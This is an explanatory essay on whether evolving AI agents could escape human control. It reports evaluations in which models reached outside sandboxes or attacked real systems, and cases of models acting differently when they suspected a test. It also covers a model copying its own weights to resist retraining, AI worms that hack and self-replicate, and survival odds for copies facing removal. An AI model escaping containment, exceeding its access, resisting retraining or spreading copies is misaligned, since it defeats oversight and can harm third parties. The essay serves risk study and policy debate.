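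Recent models reached outside, or tried to, in roughly a fifth to a third of scenarios, but they misused what they found far less often than earlier models did. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures for the most serious category, using outside resources without reasonable authority. Claude Mythos 5 did this in 25.8 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 percent. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and the Claude 5.5 models, the figure was between 0.6 and 1.6 percent.

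When the researchers described the sandbox's limits and told the models to stop and report if they lacked permission, the models reached outside it 68 to 96 percent less often. With two further safeguards, unauthorised use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1 percent for Mythos 5.

The researchers made the scenarios tempting on purpose and ran the models without the safeguards of the finished products, so the results don't estimate how often agents escape in ordinary use. Anthropic hasn't fully established why the newer models did better, though it suspects that training them to respect boundaries helped.

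The tests mostly measured whether a model would leave its sandbox when it could. That question did not arise in Tierra because the barrier worked regardless of what the organisms did. If a sandbox has holes, safety depends on the agent's tendency to stay inside, and that tendency can change. In earlier experiments, agents that updated their own memories or weights became less likely to refuse harmful requests. If agents reproduced, selection could also favour those that took useful resources from outside.

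### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's figures from separate behavioural audits. In 43 percent of transcripts, an automated judge found that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figures for three other recent models were 32 to 36 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

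A model might behave better in response to signs that it is being watched, in which case the tests make it look safer than it is. It might also behave worse in response to signs that nothing real is at stake.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute gives some support to the second possibility. The institute was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on, which it no longer does. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute then repeated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations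 where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief therefore cannot explain all the behaviour. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such actions as evidence of a problem even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

A model can be connected to outside systems even when it has been told that it isn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Containment can also fail when the environment is set up as intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* mentions that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models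 had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

These incidents are relevant to Ray's assumptions about the boundary, but they provide no evidence about selection, because none of the agents belonged to an evolving population. People opened the boundary on purpose in one case and by accident in four others, and in OpenAI's case the models found a hole in it.

### What isolation costs

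Network Tierra gave its organisms only short reports about other machines, and reliable reports were enough to preserve their sensing code. But live data usually requires an outgoing request, and those requests caused the congestion.

Researchers can avoid outgoing requests by recording real prices or weather and copying the recordings onto an isolated computer. Programs there can adapt to the data without sending anything out, but they cannot earn money or learn how the outside world responds to their actions. That may be acceptable for an evolution experiment. Spore.fun's agents, however, had to sell tokens to survive, so recordings would not have been enough for them.

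Output can also be restricted. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal to limit an AI to yes-or-no answers. Some of Cohen's viruses took less than 4,000 bytes, or 32,000 bits. At one answer a day, an AI would need almost 88 years to send out a program of that size. But people intend to act on the answers, and a single false "yes" about whether a drug is safe could kill many people. Limiting the number of bits is therefore more effective at restricting what code can get out than what people can be persuaded to do.

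The trade-off between containment and usefulness is old. Cohen thought preventing viruses might be infeasible if people wanted to share programs widely. O'Rahilly and Kaviani write that each permission makes an agent more useful but increases the damage a mistake could do. Chalmers's leakproof world, which lets nothing in or out, is the extreme case of containment.

### Agents that nobody can switch off

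If the other safeguards in Network Tierra failed, anyone who hosted the software could still shut it down at any time, which would be a local catastrophe for the organisms. Spore.fun's developers could likewise stop any of its agents.

Someone can cut the power to any computer, so the practical problem is finding all the copies and getting every owner to act. Suppose an agent keeps one copy with each of several unconnected hosting companies, and each company has a 90 percent chance of finding and closing its copy before the agent can replace it. The agent then has a 10 percent chance of surviving with one host, 65 percent with ten, and 99.5 percent with fifty.

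Partial shutdowns therefore also select for agents that spread widely. Ray's team used this effect deliberately when it periodically killed every organism on one machine. Cohen noted a related difficulty with removing viruses. If a system keeps running during the clean-up, infected programs can reinfect clean ones, so either the removal has to spread faster than the virus or people have to interrupt some services.

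The copies are much easier to shut down if they all depend on something that one organisation controls. An agent that rents its language model from a developer stops working when the developer closes its account, no matter how many servers it runs on. If an agent instead runs its own copy of a model's weights, it needs only money and a willing host to keep running.

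## Will evolving AI stay under human control or go feral?

People still decide which AI systems to copy, and nobody has shown a population of AI agents that reproduces and evolves without human involvement. But in tests, AI models have become much better at copying themselves to other computers. Researchers disagree about how close this brings AI to escaping human control and how bad an escape would be.

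### Domesticated animals and AI

In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry applies the distinction between domesticated and feral animals to AI. A species is domesticated when people control its reproduction, and animals that escape and breed on their own are feral. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated. Domesticated animals aren't always gentle, because their character depends on what their breeders want. People bred pit bulls, for example, for aggression towards other animals.

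The debate goes back to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Earlier accounts of AI risk usually involved one powerful system in a leading laboratory acquiring dangerous goals through a flaw in its training. Hendrycks instead considered many AI agents acting in the world, and compared dangerous ones to an invasive species. If some agents are better at keeping resources and spreading copies of themselves, they become more common, whether or not anything went wrong in training.

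Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, responded in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they use a framework from Godfrey-Smith to argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent beings direct it. The people who select AI systems can plan ahead and may want them to be docile and obedient, so even ruthless competition between companies need not produce AI with drives for survival and dominance.

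They do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems, if they went feral and competed without human supervision, could pose "a grave danger to human societies".

Which traits lead to more copies matters far more than whether selection by companies counts as truly Darwinian, and breeders can be wrong about those traits. Ofria controlled which organisms survived in Avida and still got ones that played dead.

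### Why evolution could make simple AI dangerous

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made this argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, and they distinguish two scenarios.

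In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an example, because researchers choose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. Tierra is the standard example of such selection, although Ray kept its organisms inside a virtual machine.

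Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. A Tierran parasite has 45 instructions, and a flu virus has no intelligence at all. Evolvable AI could therefore be dangerous well before it matched human intelligence, which the researchers consider an arbitrary threshold. They think a more critical threshold is the level of complexity at which AI can keep evolving to become more complex.

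Experiments in digital evolution support only part of this argument. Parasites and cheaters evolved quickly in Tierra, but its programs then stopped producing anything new. No artificial world has clearly passed the threshold that Müller and colleagues describe.

They have two reasons to expect AI to evolve differently from Tierra. One is that AI could acquire useful parts ready-made. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by copying a gene that an unrelated lineage has already evolved. The biologist Rob Brooks explains in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* that a language model could similarly predict which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them. An agent that can search the internet may download what it needs instead of relying on random code, which is unlikely to work.

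The other reason is that AI can pass on what it learns. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a useful mutation. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine already do this when they write a better tool and their offspring inherit it.

The release says that AI reproduction must be under centralised, "absolute and complete" human control. Müller and colleagues want complete control because partial control selects for whatever evades it, as in the calculation of how filters favour the variants they miss.

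People can no longer control every copy of every AI model, because anyone can duplicate a model whose weights are public. A rule could still forbid people from releasing agents that copy themselves, but it would be hard to enforce.

### Do people's choices keep AI tame?

Boudry replied in the same journal in July 2026 with a condensed version of an essay. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that current AI is thoroughly domesticated. Companies, regulators and customers all want systems that are helpful and obedient, and developers retrain the ones that misbehave. Greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape or dominate. For instance, chess computers have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control.

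The chess example is good evidence that a program can be skilled without being ambitious. But a chess program can only choose moves, so controlling it was never difficult. We can infer little from the example about agents that write code and use the internet.

Boudry was also answering the April paper's objections to his work with Friederich. One was that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because they have more of it.

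Another objection is that AI has no single breeder. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may favour whatever holds users' attention, and criminals may favour skill at hacking. Boudry replies that this still isn't blind selection. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan, and their different preferences produced different breeds. If criminals breed a harmful AI, the harm comes from human intentions.

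I think Boudry is right about where such traits would come from, but I find this only partly reassuring. If someone breeds an agent to resist removal and it later starts to reproduce by itself, it keeps that trait. People who deliberately breed dangerous AI could therefore start an ecosystem scenario.

### The biologists' answer and Boudry's response

In *Reply to Boudry*, published alongside Boudry's letter, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even AI under human control can go wrong, because developers judge complex systems by their behaviour without fully understanding how they work. Tests may then miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, ten thousand tests have only about a 1 percent chance of revealing it, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures.

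Boudry acknowledges this risk in *What Does AI Want?* but points out that dog breeders also selected for behaviour and appearance for millennia without knowing anything about genes. However, a dog that attacks people once in a million encounters can do only limited damage. An AI system can have millions of identical copies, and a failure triggered by a particular situation could occur in many of them at once.

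They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues write that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire more abilities, including replication. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, by imitating deceptive people in their training text, much as a model can profess love without feeling any. In biology, deception spreads because it helps deceivers pass on more copies of their genes, but Boudry says a released model's future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

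That is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that developers select against deception by retraining models that show it. If developers keep the versions that appear honest, appearances do affect which versions spread. This selects against deception that developers detect, and may favour deception that they miss. The model wouldn't need any interest in its own survival for this to happen, since the organisms that played dead had none.

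Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that people who invoke the principle often ignore the harm of going without a technology. He cites, for example, the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine during the pandemic over a risk of blood clots, even though COVID-19 itself caused far more clots. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special caution.

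The April paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry called this overblown, because the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues answered that they meant people knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases could reach humans, and could have regulated those routes more strictly.

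The two sides are closer on policy than they appear in this exchange. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. He thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, either by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. He mainly disputes that current techniques are bringing this close and that it would end the world.

### What computer viruses can tell us

Boudry expects feral AI to lead to an arms race like the one over computer viruses. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected. After decades of this, viruses have caused no truly catastrophic harm.

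They have still caused a lot of harm. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, recall that in 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Later that year, NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. Both exploited a flaw whose patch had been available for months.

Defenders have also had an advantage that evolving AI might remove. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws those attacks rely on stops it. Viruses that disguise their code usually change how they look without gaining new abilities, and people write the improved versions. The history of viruses therefore shows that defenders can keep up with human programmers, but not that they could keep up with a program that found new attacks itself and passed them on.

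Boudry also compares feral AI to parasites, which rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is reasonable to expect where the parasite depends on its host, and feral AI would depend on working computers. But in Tierra, hyper-parasites drove the parasites they exploited to extinction, so it isn't a law of evolution. Boudry notes that early humans probably wiped out many large animals too, but argues that feral AI, unlike those humans, would face intelligent opponents in the form of domesticated AI.

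Defenders can use AI too. David Lie, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, says in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) that AI can help fix weaknesses as well as find them. Which side gains more may depend on how quickly people install the fixes, and many had not installed the available fix when WannaCry spread.

### Can AI models copy themselves?

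The danger that both sides accept depends on AI reproducing independently. To do this, an AI would have to copy its files to another computer and run them there, obtain computing power, and survive attempts to remove it. For the biologists' argument to apply fully, its copies would also have to evolve. Tests have covered copying and running the files far better than the other steps.

The UK AI Security Institute created RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of skills that self-replication requires. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

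Scores on separate skills can exaggerate the ability to do everything in sequence. An agent with an independent 60 percent chance of completing each of four necessary steps would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. The institute's models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep access to it. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), also found significant obstacles to lasting self-replication, including models' difficulty retaining information.

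In 2026, researchers tested the whole copying sequence. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study from Palisade Research, instructed models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a language model there. An attempt succeeded if the copy answered questions. The table gives success rates with and without the runs in which the model refused the task:

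| Model | Succeeded, excluding refusals | Succeeded, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights anyone can download. The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so these scores are probably out of date.

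In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to others in Finland and India. Each new copy broke into the next machine. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it.

The researchers had made the task easier by telling the agents which server to attack, giving each server a single simple weakness, and using no defensive software. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines to break into would probably be the main bottleneck on the real internet.

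Müller and colleagues cite this study as evidence that AI can already make unauthorised copies of itself. It is good evidence that the models can copy themselves, but the researchers had told them to do it. The copying was unauthorised only in the sense that an imaginary server owner had not agreed to it.

By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. But particular circumstances can prompt an attempt. Air and colleagues mention an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without such training, it did so in 0.5 percent of trials.

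Some developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally treated autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer includes it among the thresholds. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category that doesn't affect whether the company may release a model.

### A worm that adapts as it spreads

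The most complete demonstration so far is the prototype worm that Guan and colleagues described in June 2026. It uses a freely available language model to study each machine and devise an attack for it, instead of carrying a fixed set of attacks.

The researchers released it 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it found weaknesses on 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1, and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. The longest chains reached seven generations, meaning seven steps of copying from the starting machine.

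Only 44 percent of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. The rest failed mostly because the model made mistakes in the code it wrote. The worm spread anyway because different copies kept trying the same machines. Once it had control, it replicated 88 percent of the time, using installation tools that the researchers had supplied.

The network was easy to attack because the researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, and no machine had antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm spread at a roughly constant rate and then slowed, whereas an unrestricted replicator would double at regular intervals.

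One result supports the biologists' point about acquiring ready-made parts. The researchers added three machines with weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended. Given published information about these weaknesses, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It acquired a new ability from text, whereas Tierra's organisms would have needed the right mutations.

### Can copies get computing power and survive removal?

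An independent AI needs computers to run on, which it can pay for or steal. The self-funding agents described earlier, including Spore.fun's, provide little evidence that agents can cover their own computing costs for long.

A program that steals computing power doesn't need an income. In a separate test by Guan and colleagues, the worm installed its language model and a copy of itself on machines with suitable graphics processors in 22 of 32 attempts. In the main runs, the researchers supplied the language model from a shared pool of processors, so those runs don't show the worm running entirely on stolen computing power.

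Only five of the 33 machines represented computers powerful enough to run the model. Copies on the others would have to send their questions to one of those five. Guan and colleagues emphasise that such a worm has no single point of failure, but defenders could stop its reasoning by finding a small minority of the infected machines.

Nobody has shown that copies can survive determined attempts to remove them, since neither experiment included defenders. For a population to last, each copy must on average produce at least one successor before someone removes it. In the third round of copying in one of Palisade's experiments, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. At that rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts to produce one successor. If an attempt takes between half an hour and an hour, as Air and colleagues report for each replication, a copy would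 have to survive for roughly 8 to 17 hours to replace itself.

Defenders who found and removed copies faster than that would make the population shrink. Air and colleagues note that in practice organisations typically take about ten days to detect an intruder. A self-replicating model should be easier to notice than most intruders, because it has to move a lot of data. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes. But companies that work with AI routinely transfer such files, and a smaller model would leave fewer traces.

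The calculation also leaves out refusals, which were common. With refusals included, only 6 of 421 third-round runs succeeded, so a copy would need about 70 attempts. The calculation also assumes that there are always other vulnerable machines within reach.

In February and March 2026, METR studied how likely advanced AI was to go rogue. In *Rogue's Gallery*, Vermes quotes METR's prediction that the "plausible robustness of rogue deployments" will increase substantially within months, which would make it easier for rogue AI to survive. This is a forecast by experienced evaluators, not a measurement of how long copies last.

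### Would the copies evolve?

Computers copy a model's weights exactly, so the heritable differences that evolution needs would have to come from somewhere else, such as the prompts, memories or code that an agent passes to its copies.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking AI systems for five properties that together would make evolution possible. Instead of asking only how capable a model is, regulators would ask "Can this system become a lineage?" Their properties show how differently two existing systems fall short:

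| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Adaptive worm |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces by itself | No, the researchers' software picks parents and runs the process | Yes, within a test network |
| Passes on changes | Yes | Possible, but not measured |
| Produces variation | Yes, by rewriting its code | Possible, because it can edit its code |
| Undergoes selection | Yes, through tests that people chose | Not measured |
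| Has access to outside systems | No | Only to other test machines |

The worm adapts to each machine, but its language model stays the same. Guan and colleagues measured how far it spread, but not whether inherited differences made some lines of copies spread better than others. There seems to be no published case of a language-model agent that combines all five properties and, through selection, becomes better at surviving.

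Rana and Singh want developers to record how each agent descends from earlier ones, including changes to its prompts, memories and tools as well as its weights. They would also prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision. These rules could help with companies that follow them, but not with someone who releases a worm on purpose.

A feral AI population would start with traits that people had bred into it. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still resemble pets more than wolves, and are more likely to lick people than bite them. AI may lose its domesticated traits sooner. A model that refuses to break into a computer leaves no copy there, so selection would work directly against refusing.

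Palisade's results suggest that selection could begin with the prompt. The models it tested often refused to attack a server, and the refusal rate depended partly on how the prompt described the task. Each copy in the chain across four countries received its parent's prompt unchanged. If agents rewrote the prompt before passing it on, versions that led to fewer refusals would leave more copies, and the population could become less likely to refuse, and so less domesticated, without any change to the model's weights.
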